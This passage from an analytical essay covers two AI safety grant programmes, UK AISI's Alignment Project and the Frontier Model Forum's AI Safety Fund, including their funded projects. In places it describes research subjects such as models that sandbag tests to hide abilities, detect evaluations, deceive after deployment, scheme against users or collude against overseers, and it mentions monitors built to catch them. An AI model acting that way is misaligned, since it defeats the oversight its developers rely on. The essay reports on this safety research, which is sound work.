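Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit a short form called an expression of interest. They first confirmed that their organisation was eligible and could pass legal and financial checks. They had 500 words to describe the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and a timetable, and 200 to justify the budget. They also listed their five most relevant research outputs and chose the AISI priority area that best fitted the proposal.

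UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for judging proposals:

- Relevance: the project fits the fund's objectives and addresses a well-defined problem.
- Feasibility: the methods are realistic for the time and budget, and the team has considered what might go wrong.
- Innovation: the work goes beyond small improvements to existing research.
- Actionability: the project has tangible outputs and a plan for getting them to people who could use them. Reviewers also consider the needs of industry and regulators.
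- Capacity: the team has the right expertise and track record, and is asking for a reasonable amount.

A proposal had to pass all five criteria. This could hurt speculative theory, which may be highly original but have no obvious user for years. But AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments, or between immediate and long-term benefits. It also accepted non-technical proposals that fitted its priorities. Career changers could apply, but under the capacity criterion they were less likely to succeed without evidence that they had delivered relevant work before.

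AISI had asked Challenge Fund applicants to propose research that would not happen without its money. The Alignment Project's criteria include no such test, although applicants had to explain in the budget section why they needed the grant.

AISI's own researchers reviewed the expressions of interest. AISI calls them research sponsors because they go on to advise the shortlisted teams. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions, and 800 forms at the full word limits would total almost a million words. AISI had planned to announce the shortlist one week after the deadline. Many proposals probably got a quick reading, although reviewers could start on early applications before the deadline and AISI may have extended its timetable. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback.

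### The full proposal

AISI shortlisted 101 teams and planned to give each three or four weeks to write a full proposal and a detailed budget with help from a research sponsor. The sponsor could suggest changes to the scope, methods and costs, and checked the application before submission. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), the teams also worked on their "theory of change", an explanation of how the research would lead to safer AI. This step could help a mathematician who has a relevant result but has never had to explain why an AI developer should care about it.

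Expert reviewers then assessed the full proposals without the sponsors' involvement, and a board made the final decisions. AISI called this board the selection board in its guidance. In February it referred to a moderation board, which is probably the same body.

According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the funders did their own scoring in the final assessment, after AISI's researchers had cut more than 800 applications to 101. If the other funders joined only then, they could choose only from the 101 proposals AISI had kept. AISI's guidance doesn't explain how the funders settled disagreements or decided who would pay for a project that several of them wanted.

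| Stage | Proposals | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | More than 800 | n/a | 100% |
| Shortlist | 101 | Under 13% | Under 13% |
| Grant | 60 | 59% | Under 7.5% |

Around 700 applicants failed to reach the shortlist, and only 41 teams were rejected afterwards. AISI's researchers therefore had more influence over the outcome than the rules for the final decision suggest, despite having no seat on the panel.

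More than half of the shortlisted teams won grants, and the money added during the round probably raised that share. If AISI awarded the whole £27 million, the average grant was about £450,000. The original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects of that size, or a third of the shortlist. AISI had planned to notify applicants in November 2025 but announced the winners three months later, though it may have told some applicants privately before the announcement.

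### Payment and its effect on small teams

Because AISI pays monthly in arrears, grant-holders usually have to spend money before they receive it. Suppose a two-person nonprofit wins £120,000 for a year's work. It spends £10,000 in the first month and sends AISI a report. If the payment takes another month to arrive, the nonprofit needs £20,000 of its own to cover both months. A university can draw on its reserves, but a new nonprofit may have to borrow or delay hiring.

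AISI may make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances. It pays organisations rather than individuals, so it may pair an independent researcher with a host organisation that receives and manages the grant. A host with reserves could pay the researcher while waiting for AISI's money.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the grant covers 100% of eligible costs, including a share of overheads such as rent and accounting. A team can claim 20% of its labour costs as overhead without calculating or documenting its true overheads, which saves small organisations work.

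Other terms leave the team to bear some costs and risks. The grant can't include a contingency reserve, and it doesn't cover the cost of registering a new organisation. AISI pays in pounds, and foreign applicants convert their budgets at the exchange rate on the day they apply. If the pound then falls by 5% against the dollar, an American team with a £200,000 grant loses the equivalent of £10,000, with no reserve in the grant to cover it.

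AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it funds directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. It preferred teams to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. A group that already employs its researchers can do this, but a new professor might need half a year to hire a postdoctoral researcher. AISI therefore let applicants include recruitment time in their plans and start later if necessary. The money could pay PhD students for work on the project but was not meant to support a whole four-year PhD.

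AISI does not negotiate its standard grant agreement, although other funders may use their own terms. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. Monitoring typically includes a monthly call with the research sponsor, whereas NSF requires annual reports.

Grant-holders own the intellectual property they create, but must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it, which the fund can pass on to others. This might allow the companies in the coalition to use the results without paying, but AISI didn't specify in its answer to applicants who could receive such a licence. AISI also told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the project and the source of the money, and that venture investment might bring extra conditions on commercial or sensitive information.

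### The advisory board

The launch announcement named seven advisers. Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser are computer scientists who have both won the Turing Award. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Andrea Lincoln is a computer scientist at Boston University. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. The other two are Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Marcelo Mattar, who works on psychology and neural science at New York University.

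Accounts of the board's role vary. According to the UK AISI website, the advisers' task is to guide the fund's "direction and research focus". In February the UK government described the fund as "led by" the board, although AISI had told applicants that it led the program itself. AISI's account is more convincing, since its staff ran the call and advised the applicants, and none of the selection steps it published gives the advisers a vote.

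If the board did influence the fund, it probably did so through the fund's scope. Goldwasser and Lincoln both praised methods that provide provable guarantees of alignment in their statements on the fund's website. Theory is prominent in the fund's priorities, and UK AISI deliberately chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. But AISI's alignment team was already interested in theory, so it may have prioritised theory without the board's influence.

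Two of the advisers have ties to organisations involved in the project. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, which became a funder seven months after the government named him as an adviser. AISI promised to take conflicts of interest into account from the first review onwards. Neither tie is much of a concern if the advisers only commented on broad research priorities, but both would be more serious if the advisers also discussed individual proposals.

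### The second round

In February 2026, AISI and the government promised that a second round would open that summer. AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave the same date in March. By August, the fund's home page described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. AISI gave no reason for the change.

AISI added in the notice that it expected to run further academic grant programs, but it named none and gave no budget or opening date. It also did not say whether "academic" programs would accept companies and independent nonprofits, as the Alignment Project had. In 2025, AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again in a later round, but that advice is of little use to most of them until a new call opens.

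Several of the people behind the fund had left AISI by then or were about to. Geoffrey Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) that he was leaving his post as AISI's chief scientist. He was moving back to California for family reasons and would remain an adviser. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from AISI's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory, to form a nonprofit called Sequent.

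The new organisation is now called Resolution. Its founders include Irving and two other members of the AISI team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. They hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, roughly three to four times the size of the Alignment Project. They plan to spend it mainly on their own research but may later make grants to other groups.

Neither Irving nor Resolution linked these departures to the second round, and AISI could have changed its plans for unrelated reasons. The departures may matter more to existing grant-holders, because AISI's alignment team was to support them throughout their projects and some may have had to change sponsors partway through.

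## What the Alignment Project asked for and what it funded

A second round is unlikely in 2026, so the Alignment Project's influence depends on its research agenda and the 60 projects it has already chosen. UK AISI built the agenda around two questions: how to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security" even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. It calls work on the first question "AI control" and work on the second "AI alignment", though the fund's name uses "alignment" for both.

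Each priority area consists of questions for one discipline or line of research. The areas include computational complexity theory, economics and game theory, learning theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography, and the evaluation of AI systems. AISI also prioritized research on controlling untrusted AI systems.

UK AISI advised researchers to go straight to their own subject in the agenda rather than read all of it, so an economist could find a problem described in familiar terms without first learning the alignment literature. NSF, by contrast, had asked every applicant to fill in the same template. AISI also accepted proposals on problems missing from the agenda, as long as the proposals addressed one of the two main questions.

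### How three disciplines bear on alignment

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much computation different problems require. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, for example, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Alignment researchers would like checking an AI system's work to be similarly easier than doing it, because people will have to supervise systems whose work they could not do themselves. They call this problem scalable oversight.

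In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, later AISI's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed that two AI systems should debate each other while a human judges which gave the more truthful and useful information. But a dishonest debater might win with an argument so long and complicated that nobody can find the flaw in a reasonable time. Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, is meant to prevent this. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability. The mathematical guarantee only holds if the estimator has more computing power than the prover by a certain factor, so the method could require a lot of computing power for the most capable models. One open question in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is whether another protocol could guarantee honest or correct answers with less computing power.

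Nine of the ten questions AISI lists on improving debate refer to this one protocol. It lists no questions under "moonshots", which are entirely new approaches to the alignment problem. AISI said the level of detail varied mostly because of what its staff and collaborators had worked on so far, and told applicants not to read it as a ranking.

Economists have long studied how to get good work from someone whose aims and abilities are partly hidden. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* takes one of its questions from a 2015 result by Carroll, who showed that a simple share of the proceeds can be the best contract when a client doesn't know everything a contractor could do. Suppose the client pays the contractor half of a project's value. The client knows of one method that would produce £100 of value and cost the contractor £20 in effort, leaving the contractor £30 ahead. The contractor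 may know other methods but will only use one that leaves them at least £30 ahead. Their pay must then be at least £30, so the project must be worth at least £60 and the client keeps at least £30.

This guarantee fails if the contractor can hurt the client without losing pay, for example by selling the client's secrets. Carroll's proof assumes that no severely harmful action is available, which is a risky assumption about an AI system with unknown abilities. AISI asks which arrangement is best without that assumption, given that restrictions may make a system both safer and less useful.

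Learning theory is about what a system will learn from its data. Training examples don't determine how a model will behave in every situation, because infinitely many functions fit the same examples and differ elsewhere. The model's inductive biases determine which function it learns. These biases come from choices such as the network's architecture and its optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training. In the worst case described in UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a model behaves exactly as its developers want during training but pursues harmful goals after release. AISI wants to know which optimisers and architectures most strongly favour helpful behaviour over deception.

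### Ten of the 60 projects

AISI, CIFAR, Stanford University and the ELLIS Institute, a machine learning institute in Tübingen, have together announced details of ten of the 60 projects. The table classifies these ten, and its last column gives the priority area that seems closest to each, although several would fit more than one.

| Subject | Institution | Main discipline | Closest priority area |
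|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Machine learning | Computational complexity |
| Mechanism and information design | Yale and MIT | Economics and game theory | Economics and game theory |
| Energy-conserving optimisers | Stanford | Physics | Learning theory |
| Mathematical model of misalignment | Stanford | Applied mathematics | Learning theory |
| Data on human preferences | Stanford | Statistics | Learning theory |
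| Models' awareness of being tested | ELLIS Institute | Machine learning | Evaluation |
| Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | Toronto | Economics and game theory | Economics and game theory |
| Corrective training after release | Alberta | Statistics | Learning theory |
| Simulated physics data | Toronto | Physics | Learning theory |
| Rates of very rare failures | Alberta | Statistics | Evaluation |

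Of the ten projects, three are mainly in statistics, two in machine learning, two in physics, two in economics and game theory, and one in applied mathematics. Universities run eight of them, and an independent nonprofit (LawZero) and a research institute run one each. No company runs a project, although companies could apply.

Only the four Canadian grants, at Toronto and Alberta, have published amounts. Each is roughly £90,000 for the first year, near the bottom of the fund's range of £50,000 to £1 million. The ELLIS Institute (2026) doesn't give a sum, but its grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. That would be £100,000 per researcher per year if the grant were the usual £1 million maximum. The Canadian projects may therefore be much smaller than some of the others.

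The ELLIS team studies whether models can tell when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better during a test than in ordinary use, the test result is misleading. The researchers will publish benchmarks, methods for finding this awareness inside a model, and ways of reducing it. They will also publish recipes for "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the problem.

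Bei Jiang's project at Alberta deals with failures too rare for ordinary tests to reveal. If a chatbot passes all of 10,000 independent tests, testers using a standard statistical rule can conclude only that its true failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million conversations could produce 30,000 failures. Other fields have better tools for estimating the odds of rare events, and Jiang plans to adapt them to language models.

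At the same university, Linglong Kong is examining whether further training can reliably correct a model that has started to cheat or deceive after release. According to Brooks, developers may turn out to need more fundamental safeguards, so a negative result would also be useful.

In one of the two Toronto projects, Zhijing Jin uses game theory to look for guarantees about several AI agents working together. In the other, Yonatan Kahn will generate training data from particle physics simulations. Because the researchers know the true quantities behind simulated data, they can check whether a model has learned them or makes good predictions some other way.

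Stanford has two projects besides the one on optimisers, according to its management science and engineering department's announcement, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Ben Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi is leading a team, including Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, that asks what data an AI agent would need to reflect people's honest preferences.

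*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) may have come from an eleventh project. The paper is about a stage of training between a language model's initial training and its final tuning. It acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, so the two funders sometimes pay for the same work.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

Language models learn from web pages, where facts, opinions and lies can look much the same. LawZero is developing what it calls a contextualization system, which tracks where a text came from and how trustworthy it is. For example, a model might learn that a company selling a diet claims it cures cancer, rather than learning that the diet cures cancer. According to UK AISI, this could also stop the model from picking up undesirable behaviour from the way people write.

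The other part of the project divides the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people or follow a hidden agenda.

This resembles what complexity theorists call a prover-verifier game, in which a weaker but trusted verifier tries to solve problems with help from a stronger, untrusted prover. In its agenda, AISI invites researchers to work out which problems such a game can solve reliably and whether those are the problems that matter in practice.

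To succeed convincingly, LawZero would need to build a checker that rejects false hypotheses even when a more capable model tries to mislead it. The team would also have to show that the written exchange reflects how the system reaches its conclusions, because two models could learn to produce plausible explanations that have little to do with their answers. It would also need a way to measure agency in order to tell whether the training had reduced it.

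AISI's agenda also cites a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's founder, and colleagues as a Bayesian approach to scalable oversight. A Bayesian system gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. Exact calculations soon become impractical, since just 30 yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations. AISI therefore expects that theorists will have to accept weaker guarantees, such as a proof that nobody could distinguish a system's approximate answers from exact ones by observing what happens.

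### Bengio's two roles

AISI doesn't explain how it handled Bengio's conflict of interest as both LawZero's founder and an adviser to the fund. Its pages about the advisers, the selection process and the winners don't show whether he saw any proposals, commented on them or withdrew from discussions.

AISI's announcement of the winners identifies Bengio as LawZero's founder but doesn't mention that he advises the fund. The UK government's press release about the same awards lists him as an adviser, with his positions at the Université de Montréal and the research institute Mila, but doesn't mention LawZero. Someone who read only one of them would not learn of the conflict.

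AISI's published selection rules keep research sponsors off the final panel but don't specify whether advisers could take part. AISI also recommends Bengio's work to applicants in its agenda. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because he is one of the most cited researchers in AI and any agenda on the subject might mention him. Barring every organisation with a link to an adviser would also shrink the pool of applicants in an already small field. NSF nonetheless kept its donors' employees out of every proposal. AISI could address most of the concern by publishing a record of who withdrew from which decisions.

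### Incentives for agents with unknown abilities

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT specialise in mechanism design, the design of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. AISI's agenda cites their earlier work in its sections on information design and robust mechanism design. In February 2026, AISI described two strands of Bergemann and Morris's project. One models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time. The other concerns memory, because developers can deliberately make an AI system forget things, while employers can't do this with people.

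*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), published in September, contains some of the project's first results. In the paper, a developer knows neither what an AI agent wants nor what it can do. The agent can hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot fake an ability it lacks.

Economists have a standard result about private information called the revelation principle. If one set of rules can produce an outcome, so can a simpler set that asks people what they know and gives them no reason to lie. Bergemann and colleagues derive a version for agents that can understate their abilities but not exaggerate them. With just one strong and one weak type of agent, the rules must satisfy U(strong, reports strong) ≥ U(strong, reports weak), where U is the agent's payoff. The rules need no similar condition for the weak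 agent, because it would fail the test if it claimed to be strong.

If a company restricts any model that shows skill at hacking, a skilled model whose goals the restrictions would obstruct has a reason to fail the hacking test. The company could remove this incentive by rewarding the model enough for showing its skill, or by applying the same restrictions to every model, though that would sacrifice some usefulness.

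Bergemann and colleagues also work out which policies a designer can implement. In the standard theory, where the designer can adjust payments, a policy can be implemented if no set of agent types would gain in total by passing their assigned outcomes around in a circle. If x(t) is the outcome assigned to type t and v(t, y) is the value of outcome y to type t, then Σv(tᵢ, x(tᵢ)) ≥ Σv(tᵢ, x(tᵢ₊₁)) for every such circle. Economists call this condition cyclical monotonicity, and Bergemann and colleagues use a nested form of it for agents that can hide what they can do.

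A designer with several agents can score each one against the others' reports or link their rewards so that they compete. This could fail if the agents cooperate against the designer. AISI's agenda raises the same worry, because AI systems may be able to show each other their code or reasoning, which could make their promises more credible than people's.

The examples in the paper are stylised, so the results describe what an agent with consistent preferences would do. The theory would be most useful to developers if it led to a test that exposed abilities real models would otherwise hide. Whether such a test would work depends on whether language models respond to incentives as the mathematics assumes, which experiments would need to check. The paper's abstract doesn't cover memory, so results on that strand may come later. Andrew Koh, the third author, lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind,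 an AI company that does not back the fund.

### Optimisers that conserve energy

Training a neural network means searching for parameters that give a low loss, a measure of the model's error. Physicists picture this as a ball rolling through a landscape whose height is the loss. With most optimisers, something like friction slows the ball until it settles in a valley, but it is hard to predict which one.

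Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. The ball meets no friction and its energy stays the same, but it gets heavier as the loss falls, so it slows down in low places.

*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) gives the mass in the simplest version as m = (F − F₀)^(−η), where F is the loss, F₀ is a guess at the lowest possible loss, and η is a positive number the researcher chooses. Because the energy ½mv² is constant, the speed v is proportional to (F − F₀)^(η/2) and drops towards zero as the loss approaches F₀. Once the ball has wandered for long enough, the probability of finding it at a given point is proportional to (F − F₀)^(−ηd/2), where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and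 η = 1, a point where F − F₀ is half as large is 32 times as likely.

In early tests on small and medium-sized problems, *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (2023) found ECD competitive with the better of two standard optimisers. But ECD did poorly on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Silverstein and colleagues attribute this to a symmetry in attention, the part of a transformer that compares pairs of vectors. Rotating both vectors together leaves the comparison unchanged, so the model can move through many settings without changing its output. In physics, each symmetry of this kind implies a conserved quantity, in this case angular momentum. Energy that goes into the rotation isn't available for reducing the loss.

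The researchers broke the symmetry by adding random vectors that the model doesn't learn. ECD then became competitive with SOAP, a strong standard optimiser, while storing less information during training, though only on models with 124 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The paper is dated 2 February 2026, before AISI announced the grants, so it is groundwork for the project and not a result of it. The Stanford team plans to test ECD on larger models and to see whether a change to attention makes training faster.

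*Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent* (2026) is a theoretical paper released by other researchers after the award. It reports that ECD is sensitive to the guess F₀ but can cross barriers that trap ordinary optimisers in a poor solution.

Faster training alone would not make a model safer. The team also aims to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. This will be difficult because the probability formula depends only on the loss. If an aligned model and a deceptive one have the same training loss, ECD favours neither, and the outcome depends on which kind occupies more of the parameter space. The researchers would have to change the loss, or the rule for the mass, so that it differs between the two. A strong result would be a forecast of how often each kind of model appears over many training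 runs, followed by a change that makes the aligned kind more common.

### How the awards compare with the agenda

Five of the ten projects fit learning theory best, two fit economics and game theory, two fit evaluation, and one fits computational complexity. None is mainly about cognitive science or about information theory and cryptography. But AISI names cognitive science among the 60 winners' fields, so at least some of the other 50 projects cover it.

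The ten projects are too few to show which priorities attracted the most awards. Even a random sample of ten would miss a subject with ten of the 60 awards about one time in seven. This sample isn't random, because AISI picked three of the projects to illustrate the fund's range, and CIFAR described all four of its own.

Several winners took up questions close to ones on AISI's list. AISI had asked what determines how quickly models improve with more data and computing power, which is part of Kahn's subject. It had also asked for better ways to estimate the probability of rare events, which Jiang is trying to find, although it listed that question under complexity theory. AISI also sought tests, in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, that would work on models that might try to deceive their testers, which is close to the ELLIS project.

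In the call on the government's grants website, UK AISI welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. Its announcement of the winners doesn't say how many were new to alignment. Bengio and the ELLIS researchers already worked on AI safety, while Bergemann, Morris, Silverstein and Kahn are known for their work in economics or physics. At least three of the ten projects therefore have leaders from outside the field, though some of those leaders may have been interested in alignment before they applied.

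The sceptics' worry from 2022 about relabelled research doesn't fit the Yale and MIT project well, because its first paper develops a theory specifically for AI agents. The worry applies better to the Stanford project, which extends an optimiser that already had uses in particle physics. Silverstein and colleagues introduce their 2026 paper as part of an effort "to further accelerate progress in artificial intelligence". AISI's selection criteria have no equivalent of NSF's rule against proposals that only improve performance. The Stanford proposal might have satisfied that rule anyway, because its plan to steer models away from misaligned solutions goes beyond performance.

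## The AI Safety Fund: companies and foundations without a government

No government pays into the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 25 October 2023 with Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn (a programmer who helped create Skype), the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as the other donors. Later lists name Schmidt Sciences instead of Schmidt. The eight contributors promised more than $10 million in total, but the launch announcement, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, doesn't list individual amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether companies or philanthropists supplied most of the money.

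The US government had some influence on the fund's purpose. Earlier in 2023, the four companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their AI systems. They presented the fund as an important part of keeping that commitment. It would pay mainly for evaluations, which test what a model can do, and for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

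### From an independent administrator to an industry body

The four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable AI models, a few months before the fund's launch. They chose the Meridian Institute, rather than the Forum, to run the fund. Meridian was a nonprofit consultancy that had worked on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health. It planned to draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies, according to its *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). The plan also included an advisory committee of independent experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies.

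Neither Meridian's calls for proposals nor the Forum's announcements specify whether those company experts could read, score or veto proposals. In its calls, Meridian described the fund as "independent of its funders" and promised that applicants could win money even if they were critical of the companies. Applicants also had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. NSF was more open about the role of its donors, who could observe the review but not take part.

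In May 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing, citing a financial crisis, a decline in upcoming work and "recent shifts in policy" that had hurt US nonprofits. The Forum then took over the fund. On its website, the fund said the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" would help match research spending to new safety priorities. About six months earlier, the fund had advertised its independence from some of the same developers.

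The Forum probably knows more than a general consultancy about which tests AI developers would use. But four of the fund's contributors founded the Forum, so the fund's host agency is no longer separate from the companies.

The handover came during a grant round. Applicants submitted their proposals by the end of January 2025, while Meridian was in charge, and the Forum announced the winners on 11 December. The Forum referred to "a rigorous review process" but didn't name the reviewers or say whether Meridian had chosen the winners before it closed.

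### What the fund asked for

The fund made its first round of grants in spring 2024, to researchers it had approached. The grants were for developing new ways to evaluate the most capable models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund would pay only for research on deployed models, though outside researchers can rarely get access to unreleased ones anyway.

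Meridian opened two public calls for proposals on 18 November 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity listed six subjects. Four were about measuring how much language models could help someone develop a biological weapon, for example by troubleshooting laboratory work or helping to hide it from the authorities. The other two were about finding ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and designing safeguards that still work after users modify a model they have downloaded.

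The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity dealt almost entirely with measurement and prediction. Applicants could test whether models can find and exploit security flaws or trick people into giving up passwords. They could also forecast how AI would change the number of attacks. The fund particularly wanted uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without help from AI.

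In December Meridian added a third call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents. It covered ways to identify agents, track changes to them and detect unexpected behavior. It also covered methods of scalable oversight, which the Alignment Project approached through complexity theory. A separate topic was synthetic media, including tests of whether an attacker can remove or forge the watermark on an AI-generated image.

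Most of the subjects in the AI Safety Fund's first two calls concerned people who might deliberately use a model to do harm, whereas NSF's calls excluded research on adversaries. Only the Fund's third call dealt much with systems that might do something their users didn't intend.

The fund offered $350,000 to $600,000 for each biosecurity or cybersecurity project and up to $500,000 for each project on agents. All projects had to finish within a year, whereas NSF allowed up to four. Reviewers also considered how easily others could put the results into practice. A mathematician whose idea might take three years to work out would have had little reason to apply.

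### The grantees

The second round drew more than 100 proposals. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners, who received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000 each. The announcement gives project titles but no summaries, so the classification below is partly guesswork. The first-round column contains two projects that the Forum described in June 2025. They were complete by then, so they almost certainly date from the first round.

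| Subject | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | SecureBio; Nemesys Insights | California Institute of Technology; Faculty AI; FutureHouse; SecureBio |
| Cybersecurity | None described | Morgan State University; Nemesys Insights; University of Illinois |
| Oversight and behaviour of AI agents | None described | Apollo Research; Institute for Decentralized AI; University of Toronto |
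| Models' resistance to attack | None described | FAR.AI |
| Synthetic content | None described | None |

Nine of these 13 projects are about biosecurity or cybersecurity. SecureBio's second project could also count as research on agents, since it tests whether they can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. None of the titles mentions synthetic content, although the Forum listed it as a subject of the round. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights won grants in both rounds. Only four of the 11 second-round grantees are universities.

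Apollo Research's project is probably the closest to alignment research. It is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, or secretly pursue goals their users did not give them. The monitors are "black box", meaning they use only what an agent writes and does, not its internal workings. The Institute for Decentralized AI is working on oversight for networks of agents, and the Toronto team is studying whether interacting language models can regulate one another through sanctions.

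### Two benchmarks and a laboratory trial

The two earlier projects produced benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. A model that answers well could help a virologist whose experiment has failed, but it could also help someone who wants to cause harm. SecureBio shares the test with regulators, academics and AI companies' safety teams.

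Developers use it. Beam's developer used a version with 279 questions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers the 107 that need no images. Beam also answered 61% of questions correctly on a related test about pathogens that experts consider potential weapons. SecureBio puts the median human expert below 31%, even on questions matched to each expert's field.

Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and arranged them in a framework that follows the steps an attacker would have to take. A developer can use it to see where a model would help an attacker most and strengthen the safeguards there. In June 2025 the Forum was withholding the prompts until reviewers had considered whether publishing them would be dangerous. A description of the framework has since appeared, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)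 cites it alongside SecureBio's test.

High scores on such tests don't show that a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, paid for a trial to find out. The Forum announced the trial together with the two benchmarks but didn't say whether its share of the money came from the AI Safety Fund.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

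The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though chance could explain the gap. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

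This is weak evidence that AI gives novices little help. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants finished them that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models also dated from mid-2025, and today's are far more capable.

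The trial had clear rules about its funders, who advised on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, a board the Forum had earlier described as independent. A funder that represents AI companies might welcome a finding that AI made little difference. But the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began and assessed the results without knowing who was in which group, so it would have been hard for anyone to bias the finding.

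### Company needs or urgent hazards

AI companies test new models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities before release, and they need outside specialists to do it well. The Frontier Model Forum's website lists five workstreams: AI and biology, AI and cybersecurity, AI and nuclear security, the security of AI systems, and companies' safety frameworks. The first two were also the subjects of the fund's November 2024 calls. The Forum is also developing methods for assessing models' cyber abilities and is taking public comments on a framework about jailbreaks until 21 December 2026.

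Nemesys Insights has also tested a model for Amazon, which does not contribute to the fund. Amazon's safety framework sets a critical threshold for help with biological threats. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how Nemesys gave the model 120 prompts and had three experts score each answer. Nova Premier answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that experts thought it should definitely have refused. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's threshold.

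A company with such a framework needs this kind of test whether or not a fund exists, so some of the fund's money may have replaced what its contributors would have spent on their own testing. Even so, a shared benchmark, unlike a private one, lets regulators check a company's claims and lets smaller developers run tests they could not afford to create.

Another, less self-interested explanation for the choice of subjects is that biological weapons and cyberattacks are among the most urgent dangers from AI. Hong and colleagues point out that both governments and companies rank biological misuse among the most important emerging risks. A fund of this size could reasonably concentrate on harm that existing models might already make easier. The companies' interests largely coincide with the public's here, so the list of subjects can't show whose interests the fund had in mind.

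The fund's one-year limit on projects and its focus on current models exclude most long-term theory, even on the problems the fund considers urgent. These restrictions suit companies that need tests for their next release, but they also suit a small fund that wants quick results.

The contributing companies don't seem opposed to long-term theory. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all back the Alignment Project, where UK AISI set the priorities and theory is prominent. Amazon, which also backs the project, lists university grants for alignment techniques in its safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The same companies' money can support very different research, depending on who writes the call for proposals.

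### The remaining money

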